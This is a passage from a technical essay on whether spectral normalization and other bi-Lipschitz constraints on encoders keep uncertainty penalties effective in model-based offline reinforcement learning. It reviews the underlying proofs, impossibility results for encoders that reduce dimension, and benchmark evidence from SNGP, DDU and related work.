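w(‖∇F(x)‖ − 1)²

where F(x) is the network's output, ∇F(x) is the gradient of that output with respect to the input, and w is a weight. The term is smallest when the slope is exactly 1.

This penalty is soft, so training can still produce a slope near zero if that improves the classification enough. It is also applied only at the training inputs, so the slope could be anything elsewhere, which is where an uncertainty penalty has to work.

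Even a gradient of length 1 everywhere would not rule out collapse. The function F(x) = |x| has a slope of 1 or −1 at every point except zero, but it maps 5 and −5 to the same value. With two inputs, F(x₁,x₂) = x₁ has the gradient (1, 0), whose length is 1, so the penalty is zero. But this is the encoder from case A, which drops x₂.

The method also needs a lot of computation because training has to differentiate the gradient itself, as Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*. In a network with residual connections, requiring a slope of 1 can push each block toward copying its input, which leaves the network little room to learn.

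Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, compared the gradient penalty with spectral normalization, the alternative described next. They trained the same network with a Gaussian-process output on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, and tested how well it could tell those photographs from the house numbers in SVHN. The average AUROC over ten runs was 0.835 with no constraint, 0.777 with the gradient penalty and 0.846 with spectral normalization. Scores varied by about 0.02 from run to run, so the gradient penalty probably made detection worse, but the gain from spectral normalization is too small to be sure of.

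### Spectral normalization, step by step

Spectral normalization limits the weights directly. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a constant and applies an activation function. W can stretch a vector by at most a factor equal to its largest singular value, also called its spectral norm. Common activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never increase distances. So if the spectral norm is at most c, the layer stretches distances by a factor of at most c.

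Computing the spectral norm exactly at every training step would be slow, so implementations estimate it by power iteration:

1. Take a vector v of length 1, usually the one left over from the previous training step.
2. Compute Wv and scale it to length 1. Call the result p.
3. Compute Wᵀp and scale it to length 1. This is the new v.
4. Estimate the spectral norm as σ̂ = pᵀWv.
5. If σ̂ is above c, replace W with cW/σ̂. Otherwise leave W alone.

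Each pass enlarges v most along the direction that W stretches most, so v turns toward that direction. Suppose W is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, and v starts with equal coordinates. After one pass, v is (0.994, 0.110) and the estimate is 2.86. After a second pass, the estimate is 2.998, and the true value is 3.

The estimate can't exceed the true spectral norm, so any error leaves the layer slightly above its cap. With c = 1, dividing a layer whose spectral norm is 3 by an estimate of 2.86 would leave a norm of 1.05. Liu and colleagues found one pass per training step sufficient in their 2022 experiments. The weights change little between steps, so the estimate can become more accurate over successive passes.

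### Why the lower bound needs a skip connection

Capping the spectral norm of each layer's weights gives only the upper bound, L2. If n layers each have a spectral norm of at most c, together they stretch distances by at most cⁿ, but they can still shrink a distance to zero. For example, the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0 has a spectral norm of 1 and sets the second coordinate to zero. ReLU can also shrink distances to zero, because it maps every negative number to zero.

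L1 comes from the skip connection in a residual block, together with a cap below 1. The block computes

h(x) = x + b(x)

where b, the residual branch, is a small stack of ordinary layers. Suppose that b stretches distances by at most α, with α below 1. For two inputs x and x′,

h(x) − h(x′) = (x − x′) + (b(x) − b(x′))

The second bracket has a length of at most α‖x − x′‖. In the worst case it points directly against the first and cancels part of it, so the triangle inequality gives

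‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖b(x) − b(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − α)‖x − x′‖

If the bracketed terms point the same way, their lengths add, so the distance grows by a factor of at most 1 + α. To delete x₂, the branch would have to output −x₂, which takes a slope of magnitude 1 and so exceeds the cap.

SNGP, the method in both papers by Liu and colleagues, combines such blocks with a Gaussian-process output. After n blocks, the factors multiply:

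L1 = (1 − α)ⁿ and L2 = (1 + α)ⁿ

This result requires each block's output to have as many dimensions as its input, so that x and b(x) can be added directly. With α = 0.5 and n = 10, L1 is about 0.001 and L2 is about 58.

These are worst-case bounds. The encoder reaches the lower one only if all ten blocks shrink distances along the same direction as much as the constraint allows, as they would if b(x) = −0.5x in each. In a trained network, distances along most directions probably shrink far less. But a policy optimized for a low penalty will favor whichever direction has shrunk the most, so the average shrinkage is a poor measure of what the policy can exploit.

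### How large L1 has to be for a penalty

A positive L1 doesn't by itself make an uncertainty penalty effective. The penalty also has to rise faster than the predicted reward.

Let u(x) be the distance from f(x) to the nearest training features, so that u is zero at recorded inputs. Suppose that the predicted return rises by at most g for each unit of distance from the data. If x is at distance d from its nearest recorded input xᵢ, then u(x) is at least L1d, and

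score(x) − score(xᵢ) ≤ gd − λL1d = (g − λL1)d

If λL1 is greater than g, no novel input can score higher than the nearest recorded one. If λL1 is smaller than g, the constraint doesn't guarantee this, because each step away from the data raises the score along a direction where the encoder shrinks distances by the full factor L1 and the predicted return rises by g per unit.

In case A, the predicted return rises by 1 for each unit of x₂, so g = 1. The table shows the λ needed with ten residual blocks.

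| α | L1 | L2 | λ must exceed | L2/L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 | 1,024 | 59,049 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 613 | 10¹⁰ | 6 × 10¹² |

The last column matters because the same λ applies in every direction. If λ is just large enough for the most shrunken direction, the penalty in the best-preserved direction can be up to L2/L1 times as large as it needs to be, which is 59,049 times with α = 0.5. ANYmal walked steadily with λ at 1.0 and mostly stood in place at 2.0, so even a much smaller excess could stop a robot from doing anything useful.

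Reducing α narrows the gap, but it also pushes each block toward the identity function, so the network can learn less. Liu and colleagues (2022) describe the cap as a compromise between how much the network can express and how well it preserves distances.

The calculation assumes that the penalty grows in proportion to feature distance, but a Gaussian-process variance doesn't. With one noiseless training point and length scale ℓ, the variance is flat at first, rises fastest at a feature distance of 0.71ℓ, with a slope of 0.86/ℓ, and then levels off at 1. So λL1 has to exceed about 1.17gℓ for the penalty to grow faster than the reward anywhere. Even then, the total penalty never exceeds λ, so a policy that can move further than λ/g along a rewarding direction gains more reward than it loses to the penalty.

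The constraint also doesn't involve the model's true error. It links feature distance to input distance, but how quickly that error grows with distance depends on the robot and the floor. If the error grows faster than the penalty, the estimator is still not admissible in the sense of Yu and colleagues.

### Coefficients that void the proof

Most networks in published experiments don't satisfy the conditions of the proof. Liu and colleagues set the cap c to 6 for their Wide ResNet in the 2022 paper, and *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU) uses 3. A cap above 1 allows a residual branch to output −x₂ and delete the coordinate, so the lower bound no longer holds. Each branch in a Wide ResNet also contains two convolutions, so a cap of 6 on each one allows the branch to stretch distances by a factor of up to 36.

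The caps are high to preserve accuracy. Liu and colleagues recommend the smallest cap at which the network predicts as well as it did without one, and for convolutional layers that cap was well above 1. They suspect that the usual estimate gives imprecise control over a convolution's spectral norm, and that other parts of the network then change the norm again.

Batch normalization can make a layer stretch distances by more than the cap that spectral normalization places on its weights. It rescales each feature to a standard deviation of 1 and then multiplies it by a learned factor. If a layer's outputs have a standard deviation of only about 0.1, the rescaling multiplies them by 10, and a layer capped at 0.5 can then stretch distances by a factor of 5.

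For fully connected layers, the 2022 paper recommends a cap between 0.95 and 1, which does meet the proof's condition if nothing else rescales the layer. But the resulting guarantee is very weak. With a cap of 0.95 and twelve blocks, L1 is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so λ would have to be extremely large to compensate.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that most networks cannot strictly preserve distances because they reduce the number of dimensions, and that strict preservation is probably undesirable too. They aim for approximate preservation, so the case for the method rests more on experiments than on the inequality.

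### What the benchmarks credit

DDU uses a single network with a well-behaved feature space, and it detected unfamiliar data about as well as an ensemble of five networks. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar, DDU's feature-density score had an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.977 for the ensemble, 0.940 for SNGP and 0.937 for DUQ. On a harder pair, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, DDU scored 0.913 and the ensemble 0.921.

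DDU did much worse on ImageNet-O, a set of images collected because they fool a standard classifier. It scored 0.594 with one network and 0.632 with a wider one. Both scores were higher than those of the corresponding ensembles (0.555 and 0.580), but not far above guessing.

The paper also reports separate tests of the parts of its method, which the feature-density comparisons described earlier lacked. The table gives the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 from SVHN.

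| Network | Feature density | Classifier's own entropy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, no skip connections | 0.893 | 0.858 |
| VGG-16 with spectral normalization | 0.896 | 0.875 |
| Wide ResNet | 0.961 | 0.944 |
| Wide ResNet with spectral normalization | 0.979 | 0.941 |

Spectral normalization hardly changed the density score of VGG-16, as the theory predicts for a network without residual connections. It raised the Wide ResNet's score by 0.018. The difference between the two kinds of network was much larger, and *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* suggests that residual connections may make the model better at detecting unfamiliar images.

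But the last column weakens that conclusion, because the Wide ResNet may simply be a better network. The classifier's entropy doesn't measure distance in feature space, yet it improved by 0.086 from VGG-16 to the Wide ResNet, more than the density score did.

DDU makes a small change to the shortcuts that fits the theory well. When a standard ResNet halves the resolution of an image, its shortcut uses only the top-left pixel of each 2 × 2 patch. DDU averages the four pixels instead, so the shortcut depends on all of them.

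The evidence from SNGP is similarly mixed. In the 2020 paper, adding spectral normalization to a network with a Gaussian-process output improved detection in every image test. The largest gain was in detecting CIFAR-10 images with a network trained on CIFAR-100, where the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.746 to 0.801. In the 2022 paper, which used a different uncertainty score and reported AUROC, spectral normalization had almost no benefit on images. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, AUROC was 0.964 without it and 0.960 with it.

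The benefit was clearer on text, where spectral normalization raised a language model's AUROC from 0.941 to 0.969 for recognizing requests outside the 150 services it was trained on. Liu and colleagues also found that AugMix, which trains on altered copies of images, improved a network with a Gaussian-process output and reduced the additional benefit of spectral normalization.

In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) compared encoders with no constraint, with residual connections only, and with a full bi-Lipschitz constraint. In toy examples, the full constraint reduced feature collapse, but they attribute most of the reduction to the residual connections. The full constraint helped detect unfamiliar images on simple tasks such as MNIST (handwritten digits), but made no significant difference on harder ones such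 as CIFAR-100.

The constraint also made networks less accurate at recognizing digits in a colored version of MNIST. This is probably because an encoder forced to preserve color can make its predictions depend on it, even though color is irrelevant to identifying the digit. A camera-guided robot could likewise make worse predictions on a green floor, where it would also receive an unnecessary penalty.

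Charpentier and colleagues also tried reconstruction losses, which train a second network, a decoder, to rebuild the input from the features. This encourages the encoder to keep information the task doesn't need. In their toy examples, some of this information was still lost completely. Reconstruction helped a little on MNIST but not on CIFAR-100. Even accurate reconstruction wouldn't guarantee feature distances large enough to produce a penalty, since a decoder can amplify tiny differences.

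Pretraining made a larger difference than any of these constraints in some of their tests. For a Gaussian-process method similar to SNGP, pretraining the encoder on ImageNet raised the average detection score over five unfamiliar datasets from 80.0 to 90.2 out of 100. ImageNet's photographs are numerous and varied, so training on them encourages the encoder to learn many more distinctions.

### Detecting novelty and predicting error

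A penalty has to be high where the model is wrong, and how unfamiliar an input is gives only a rough proxy for this. Postels and colleagues corrupted images with increasingly strong blur, noise and similar effects, and measured how well each method's uncertainty separated a classifier's wrong answers from its right ones.

| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
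| Classifier's own entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |

In the driving test, the networks had to label every pixel of simulator images in which the sun set and the rain grew heavier. DDU did slightly worse than guessing on this test, although it is one of the best methods on the standard detection benchmarks. DUQ scored 0.773 on CIFAR-10 and failed to train on CIFAR-100.

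Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP is the only one of these single-network methods that consistently beats the classifier's own entropy, although its score was marginally lower on the driving images. They attribute its advantage to taking the model's prediction into account. DDU uses only the position of the features, which can be unusual for reasons that don't affect the prediction.

They also varied the strength of each constraint on MNIST and tested the networks on rotated digits. If preserving distances made the uncertainty reliable, a stronger constraint should have helped. The rank correlation between constraint strength and uncertainty quality was −0.83 for DUQ, −0.43 for DDU and 0.61 for SNGP. Only a method with a reconstruction loss had a clear positive correlation, at 0.96, although Charpentier and colleagues had poor results with reconstruction on harder images.

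Postels and colleagues suspect that the constraints preserve the wrong distance, since distances between raw images mean little. This problem matters less for ANYmal's 45 numbers than for images. None of these experiments trained a dynamics model, so they don't show whether the constraints would work better in one.

### Does a small Lipschitz constant bunch the features together?

One objection is that capping the encoder could cause the very problem it is meant to prevent. A standard result in probability, known as concentration of measure, makes the worry precise. If the inputs are independent normal variables with variance 1, and a single feature changes by at most L per unit of input distance, the chance that the feature lies more than t from its average is at most

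2 exp(−t²/2L²)

With a Lipschitz constant of L = 0.1, fewer than one input in 100,000 has a feature more than 0.5 from the average. A smaller constant makes the features cluster more tightly.

This limit applies to each feature separately and doesn't imply that whole feature vectors lie close together. The raw inputs satisfy the same inequality with L = 1. Two random inputs with 45 such coordinates are typically about 9.5 apart. After ten residual blocks with α = 0.1, their features are still at least 3.3 apart. Reducing α further raises L1 toward 1, so in a residual network a tighter cap gives a stronger guarantee against features bunching together.

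The objection is stronger for a network without skip connections. Ten layers, each with a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.5, shrink every distance by a factor of at least 1,024. If they shrink all distances equally, this does no harm as long as the uncertainty estimator adjusts to the smaller scale. For example, suppose f(x) = 0.01x and a Gaussian process on f(x) has one training point, at x = 0. At x = 3, the uncertainty is 0.0009 if the length scale is 1, and 0.9999 if it is 0.01.

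SNGP's usual setup fixes the length scale at 2.0 and relies on the encoder to spread its features to match that scale. A very tight cap could prevent this, so that even distant inputs would get a low penalty. A larger λ can correct for uniform shrinking, but not for a direction that has shrunk much more than the rest.

The VGG-16 results in DDU show no sign of bunching, since the density score was almost the same with and without spectral normalization. But the spectral normalization cap was 3, which is too high to test what happens when the Lipschitz constant is small.

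### Use in 2025 and 2026

DDU remains a reference point, and *probly* (2026) includes its uncertainty measure. More recently, some researchers, such as Jimenez and Katzfuss, have left the encoder unconstrained and looked for a better layer to take features from.

In offline reinforcement learning, the penalty still usually comes from an ensemble. An ensemble doesn't require capping the weights or choosing an input distance, but its members have no lower bound L1.

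## Why the guarantee fails when the encoder reduces dimension

The proof of the lower bound L1 requires a cap below 1 and residual blocks that each output as many numbers as they receive. Most practical encoders compress their input, so they don't meet the second requirement. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, prove that a function that turns n numbers into fewer than n cannot be bi-Lipschitz, whatever its weights, depth or caps. They don't present the mathematics as new, but note that earlier work on these uncertainty methods had overlooked it.

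### Why some inputs must merge

A positive L1 means that different inputs always have different features. Suppose a continuous encoder kept all features distinct while reducing three numbers to two. Appending a zero to each feature vector would then give a continuous function from three-dimensional space into itself that never merges two points. Brouwer proved in 1911 that every output of such a function is the center of a small ball made up entirely of outputs. But the padded features all end in zero, so they lie in a flat sheet, which contains no such ball. The encoder must therefore merge some inputs. The same argument applies to any region of inputs with some volume, however small, so limiting the range of the sensors doesn't help.

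The merged inputs can also be far apart. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous function from a sphere in three dimensions to two numbers has the same value at some pair of opposite points. For example, at any moment, two opposite points on the Earth have the same temperature and air pressure. The equivalent is true in higher dimensions. So if a continuous encoder reduces dimension, every sphere of radius r in its input space contains two inputs that are 2r apart and have identical features.

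A linear encoder shows where such pairs lie. Let

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₃)

Changing any one of this encoder's inputs alone changes the features. But if x₁ and x₂ rise by t while x₃ falls by t, the features stay the same. For example, the points (0, 0, 0) and (10, 10, −10) are 17.3 apart, but both have the features (0, 0). Spectral normalization with a cap of 1 would divide the encoder's weights by 1.73, and the features would still not change along this direction.

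For a curved encoder, the directions in which small input changes barely affect the features vary from point to point. The Jacobian at a point is the matrix of slopes of each feature with respect to each input. With n inputs and m features, it sends at least n − m independent directions to zero, so a step of length ε along one of them changes the features only by an amount proportional to ε². Smith and colleagues use this to construct collapsed pairs. They take C/ε such steps, choosing a direction again at each new point and making sure the steps don't undo each other. The input moves a distance of around C, while the features change by an amount proportional to Cε. Smaller steps make that change as small as desired.

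For the encoder f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂², the feature at (1, 0) is 1. The invisible direction is always perpendicular to the line from the origin to the input, and each step of length ε along it adds exactly ε² to the feature. After 100 steps of 0.01 from (1, 0), the input has moved about 0.96 away and the feature is 1.01. Taking 1,000 steps of 0.001 instead moves the input equally far, but the feature rises only to 1.001.

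The theorem removes the guarantee but does not prove that every penalty computed from compressed features must fail. If the only recorded input is (0, 0), the same encoder's feature is the squared distance from the data, and a penalty based on it would work everywhere. Many inputs still share a feature value, but no other input has the same value as the recorded one. This exception depends on the feature having its minimum exactly at the recorded input. Where the m features respond to m independent directions, as they do at (1, 0), a curve or surface of inputs with identical features passes through the point.

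ANYmal's encoder compresses 32 steps of history, or 1,824 numbers, into 256 features, so at every point there are at least 1,568 independent directions in which a small change to the history leaves the features almost unchanged. Most of these directions may be harmless, since a detail like the exact angle of a hip joint half a second ago probably has little effect on the next step. But the theorem doesn't distinguish harmless directions from dangerous ones, and once one layer maps two inputs to the same features, no later layer can separate them.

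### What survives downsampling

If the guarantee can't hold for the image networks in the benchmarks, it can't explain why they detect unfamiliar images as well as they do. Smith and colleagues offer a partial alternative explanation, based on the frequencies in an image. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the picture, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies are fine detail.

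Image networks reduce dimension mainly by downsampling. Every common method is equivalent to an operation that preserves the image's size, followed by keeping only every second pixel (or every third, and so on). For example, keeping every second pixel of the row 1, −1, 1, −1 gives 1, 1, which is also the result for a row of 1s, so the two rows merge. A gradual slope such as 0, 1, 2, 3 becomes 0, 2 and remains distinct from both. In general, halving the resolution keeps the lower half of the frequencies and either removes the rest or makes them look like lower ones, which is called aliasing. Blurring the image first prevents aliasing but doesn't reduce the number of images that merge.

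Two images that differ in their low frequencies will therefore stay distinct through downsampling if the residual blocks in between preserve the difference. Smith and colleagues prove that a block does so if its residual branch shrinks distances, which a cap below 1 ensures, and if the difference between the images is mostly in the low frequencies when it reaches each ReLU.

The second condition is needed because a ReLU can mix frequencies. A convolution scales each frequency separately, so a capped convolution can't enlarge the low-frequency difference. A ReLU sets some pixels to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, which spreads the content of each frequency across other frequencies. If most of the difference is in the low frequencies, this spreading can't increase the low-frequency part. The branch then cancels only a fraction of that part, and the skip connection carries the rest forward.

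The theory covers only coarse differences, which may not be the ones that matter. For example, a robot that steers by camera could trip on a thin cable, which appears in the image mostly as high-frequency detail.

To test the theory, Smith and colleagues trained small Wide ResNets on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and compared pairs of images at each of four residual blocks. With a spectral normalization coefficient below 1, the residual branch shrank the low-frequency difference for every pair. With coefficients of 3, 6 or 9, or with no normalization, it did so for 85% to 100% of the inputs, depending on the block. On handwritten digits, the figure fell to 55% in one block. The condition about low frequencies held for 86% of the original clothing pictures but only 18% to 54% of the feature maps inside the network. The conclusion was therefore usually true even where the proof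 didn't apply, and Smith and colleagues suspect their condition is stricter than necessary.

These checks support the frequency account, but they do less to explain the benefit of spectral normalization. On CIFAR-10, every block passed for all the pairs tested, even in networks with no normalization. Those networks also had the highest average scores for detecting unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, their AUROC was 0.902, compared with about 0.87 for networks using the three coefficients below 1, the only ones that meet the proof's condition. The check is also weak, because a branch can cancel 99.9% of a difference and still pass.

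### Searching for collapsed pairs

All of those pairs came from existing datasets. Smith and colleagues also searched for collapsed pairs directly, using a method that needs only gradients:

1. Start from a photograph and record its features.
2. Pick a random direction in which to change the image.
3. Remove the part of that direction that would alter the distance to the recorded features.
4. Take a small step along what is left, then repeat from step 2.

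They ran this search on 1,000 images, in some runs allowing only low-frequency or only high-frequency changes. It easily found the kind of pairs that were rare among natural photographs. The table gives the average distance the features moved on CIFAR-10 after the search moved the image by about 4.47.

| Normalization coefficient | Any change | High frequencies only | Low frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|
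| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| None | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Tight normalization helped a little. With a coefficient of 0.99, the features moved 37% farther than in the network without normalization, although this comparison is rough because the features' overall scale may differ between networks. A designer could get a similar increase in the penalty by raising λ by about a third.

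The low-frequency column is more damaging because the theory predicts that the network should preserve low-frequency changes, but they moved the features least in every network. The search had found coarse changes to the image that became fine-grained inside the network, where the theorem no longer applies. The theorem is still true, but its condition, which held often enough on ordinary photographs, failed on inputs that an algorithm had selected.

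Smith and colleagues confirmed this explanation by adding a filter after every residual block to remove high frequencies from the feature maps. The search could then no longer find low-frequency changes that left the features nearly unchanged. It could still find high-frequency ones, because the filters are designed to remove that information. The filters also greatly reduced accuracy, so they are more useful for testing the explanation than for fixing the problem.

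The search was also fairly weak, because it used random directions and was designed only to keep the features unchanged. Training optimizes a policy for reward, so among the directions with a low penalty, the policy will favor those that raise the predicted return.

### If only realistic inputs matter

Defenders of distance-preserving encoders have a good reply to the impossibility theorem. The theorem covers all possible inputs, but nearly all possible images are meaningless static, and an encoder needs to preserve distances only among inputs that could really occur. Liu and colleagues used this idea when they introduced SNGP in 2020. They described the data as lying on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and pointed out that an encoder can roughly preserve distances along such a surface even after a large reduction in dimension. In 2022, they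 cited Smith and colleagues but kept this argument.

*Too many secants* (2018) states that a bi-Lipschitz function preserves the dimension of the set it acts on. So if the realistic inputs fill a region of n-dimensional space, the encoder needs at least n features. If they form a k-dimensional surface, it needs at least k, and the shape of the surface can require more. For example, a circle is one-dimensional, but no continuous function can map it to a line without merging two of its points. *What Happens to a Manifold Under a Bi-Lipschitz Map?* (2015) describes results in which suitable random linear maps, with high probability, greatly reduce the number of dimensions while keeping distances along a surface almost unchanged.

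If x₃ is 0 for every realistic input, the encoder from three numbers to two gives the features (x₁, x₂) and preserves every distance between those inputs exactly. It still gives (10, 10, −10) the same features as (0, 0, 0), but this matters only if something produces the input (10, 10, −10).

For an uncertainty penalty, the surface must include more than the recorded data, because the penalty is meant to catch inputs missing from the log. Suppose a knee's torque was always determined by the other logged variables, so the log has no separate dimension for it. A jammed foot can change the torque independently, which adds a dimension. The resulting input is realistic but lies off the surface that the data suggest, and an encoder can preserve every distance in the log while ignoring the added dimension. The reply also shows only that a suitable encoder exists, and spectral normalization doesn't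 ensure that training finds it.

The policy's freedom to choose its actions creates a further difficulty. At each step it can set twelve joint targets to any values in a continuous range, so it controls 384 numbers over 32 steps. ANYmal's encoder takes all of them as part of the history but outputs only 256 numbers. The theorem therefore applies to the histories a policy could produce inside the model from a single logged state, and some different action sequences within the motors' limits must have the same features. The theorem doesn't establish whether any of these pairs would have importantly different outcomes.

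A learned model can also generate states that no real robot could be in. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) reports that when a planner adjusts its actions by following gradients through a world model, it drives the model into regions of feature space that training rarely or never covered, where prediction errors are large. In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026), the planner adjusts the intermediate states as well as the actions, and it could exploit the model's sensitivity to its state inputs. To prevent this, the method blocks the gradients through those inputs, so that the planner can use the model only to improve its actions.

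Even planners that use sampling instead of gradients have this problem. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested two common sampling planners on released world models and counted how often they settled on adversarial plans, which exploit the model's errors and can't be identified as bad using the model. The final rates ranged from 7% to 52%.

This is good evidence that optimization leaves the set of realistic inputs, but weaker evidence of feature collapse, because the features in the gradient-based case were also unfamiliar. A penalty on feature distance might have caught that problem, but it would not steer the planner away from unrealistic inputs whose features look familiar.

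An encoder with good bounds would tolerate small departures from realism. Suppose that L1 holds among realistic inputs and L2 holds everywhere. Let x be an input that lies within δ of some realistic input r, and let r be at distance d from a recorded input xᵢ. Then

‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖ ≥ ‖f(r) − f(xᵢ)‖ − ‖f(x) − f(r)‖ ≥ L1d − L2δ

The features stay apart as long as δ is below (L1/L2)d. For ten residual blocks with α = 0.1, the ratio L2/L1 is 7.4, so x can be up to about a seventh of d away from the realistic set. With α = 0.5, the limit is d/59,049.

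Large image classifiers seem to have very small margins of this kind. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) gradually changed one photograph toward a photograph of something else, removing from each step the part that would alter the classifier's confidence. Starting from a goose and aiming for a Scottish terrier, they reached an image that looks like an ordinary picture of the dog, but a ResNet-50 remained highly confident that it showed a goose. The method worked for every pairing of five randomly chosen images. Confidence also stayed high along the straight line between the starting photograph and the final image.

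These images are almost indistinguishable from real photographs, so a policy or a learned model could reach one without producing anything that looks strange. Networks trained to resist small adversarial changes had the same blind spots. However, the experiment held only the confidence in one class steady. Keeping that single number steady is much easier than keeping hundreds of features in place, so the result doesn't show that the underlying features had merged.

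### Encoders that keep every dimension

The guarantee can hold when the input is small enough for the encoder to keep all of it. A single ANYmal state and action have 57 numbers. An encoder can pad them with zeros to 256, which changes no distances, and then apply residual blocks with caps below 1. This design never reduces the dimension, so the proof holds. Four steps of history (228 numbers) also fit in 256 features, but 32 steps (1,824 numbers) do not.

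Some designs also avoid multiplying a small bound across many layers. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks* (2024) sets the bounds for the whole network, so a designer can choose L1 directly. It presents the lower bound as a way to control the network's sensitivity to out-of-distribution inputs.

Reversible networks go further. The input can be recovered exactly from the features, even for images, so no two inputs have identical features and complete collapse is impossible. But reversibility alone doesn't provide a useful L1, as Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020) show in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*. Many reversible networks consist of coupling blocks, which split the input into two parts and use the first to modify the second. An additive block adds an amount to the second part, which can be undone by subtraction. An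 affine block also multiplies the second part by a factor that depends on the first. If that factor is 0.1 in each of ten blocks, two inputs that differ only in their second part, by 1, have features that differ by 0.0000000001. In principle one can still recover the difference, but a penalty based on distance would be close to zero.

Training alone can make even a reversible network almost erase some differences between inputs. Behrmann and colleagues trained a reversible classifier with affine blocks to 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In its most compressed direction, the features moved by only 1.9 × 10⁻¹² for each unit of change in the image, compared with 0.06 in a similar network with additive blocks. They also trained a reversible network on a regression task whose targets lay almost on a line, and it compressed its two-dimensional input toward that line until the inverse broke down. Ordinary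 encoders drop information under the same training pressure, which reversibility didn't remove.

Adding a penalty for extreme stretching and shrinking raised the affine classifier's smallest factor to about 0.1, with no loss of accuracy. However, such penalties act only around the training images, so a network can still be unstable elsewhere. After training on CIFAR-10, Glow, a reversible network with affine blocks, could reconstruct every image in that dataset, but its reconstruction errors were infinite for 37% of texture images and for all images of random noise. Residual Flow, which uses residual blocks with a limit on how much they stretch distances, had no such failures on any of the eight datasets tested. A failed reconstruction means that no useful lower bound held for that image, though it doesn't show that the image landed on familiar features.

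So a reversible network needs global bounds for this purpose, and Behrmann and colleagues note that such bounds limit the functions it can represent. The penalty also has to use all the features. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes a reversible classifier whose final layer used only some of the features, and shows that an image's content could be changed while those features stayed the same. The other features still reflected the change, but a penalty computed from the final layer's inputs would have missed it.

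### Choosing the input distance

Even if an encoder preserves every distance, its usefulness depends on which distance it preserves. Postels and colleagues point out that a bi-Lipschitz constraint always refers to a fixed input distance, which is hard to choose for high-dimensional data. Standard spectral normalization assumes the straight-line distance between inputs.

The distance between two robot states depends on the units chosen for each reading. Suppose each of ANYmal's 45 readings is scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 in the log. Starting from a logged state, a jammed foot that raises a single knee torque by 5 moves the state by 5, while a slightly faster walk that shifts every reading by 1 moves it by √45, or about 6.7. If no other logged state is closer to either new state, a penalty that follows distance exactly will be higher for the faster walk, even if the dynamics model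 predicts that walk well and can't predict the effects of a jammed foot.

Giving torque ten times the weight would reverse the order. Reweighting like this never turns a positive L1 into zero, so the guarantee against complete collapse holds for any sensible choice of units. But the size of the penalty in each direction depends on the weights, and the log is a poor basis for choosing them. In case A, x₂ was 0 in all the recorded data, so its standard deviation is also zero. The usual rule of dividing by the standard deviation therefore can't set a weight for x₂, the one quantity that the policy exploits.

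With images and text, no choice of units makes surface distance match distance in meaning. Liu and colleagues argue in their 2022 paper that a bound on surface distance still gives some protection for distance in meaning. Their example is the word "not", which barely changes the surface of a sentence but completely changes its meaning. If a change in meaning is 100 times as large as the change on the surface, the lower bound relative to meaning is L1/100. This is above zero, but a λ large enough to compensate would greatly exaggerate the penalty for changes that affect only the wording. The argument also assumes that the encoder preserves surface distance, and reducing dimension prevents this. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is loose, because it applies the same pair of bounds to every direction, whether or not the direction matters.

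A proof that uses the wrong measure of distance can hold even when the network makes the mistake the proof was meant to prevent. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe an earlier case, in which a classifier of handwritten digits had a certified accuracy of 87%. This meant that for 87% of images, the classifier was correct and no change to the image smaller than a set limit could alter its answer. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) made changes within that limit that altered which digit a person would see, and the classifier's agreement with people fell to 60%.

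## Whether constrained encoders hold under optimization

A search for low uncertainty penalties can exploit an encoder in two ways. If L1 is too small, the search can make a large change to the input that barely changes the features, which is feature collapse. If L2 is too large, it can make a small change to the input that moves the features a long way, from an unfamiliar region to a familiar cluster, which is oversensitivity.

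### Long steps and short steps

The policy in case A takes a long step. It goes from (1, 0) to (1, 3), and the features stay where they were.

Suppose that a novel state's features lie 5 units from the nearest recorded ones, and that the penalty is negligible within 0.5 units. To avoid the penalty, the policy has to move the features by 4.5 units. With ten residual blocks and α = 0.1, L2 is 2.6, so the state must change by at least 1.7. With α = 0.5, L2 is 58, and a change of 0.08 may be enough. Such a small change makes little difference to a real robot, so the model's prediction is probably as wrong as before, even though the penalty is now negligible.

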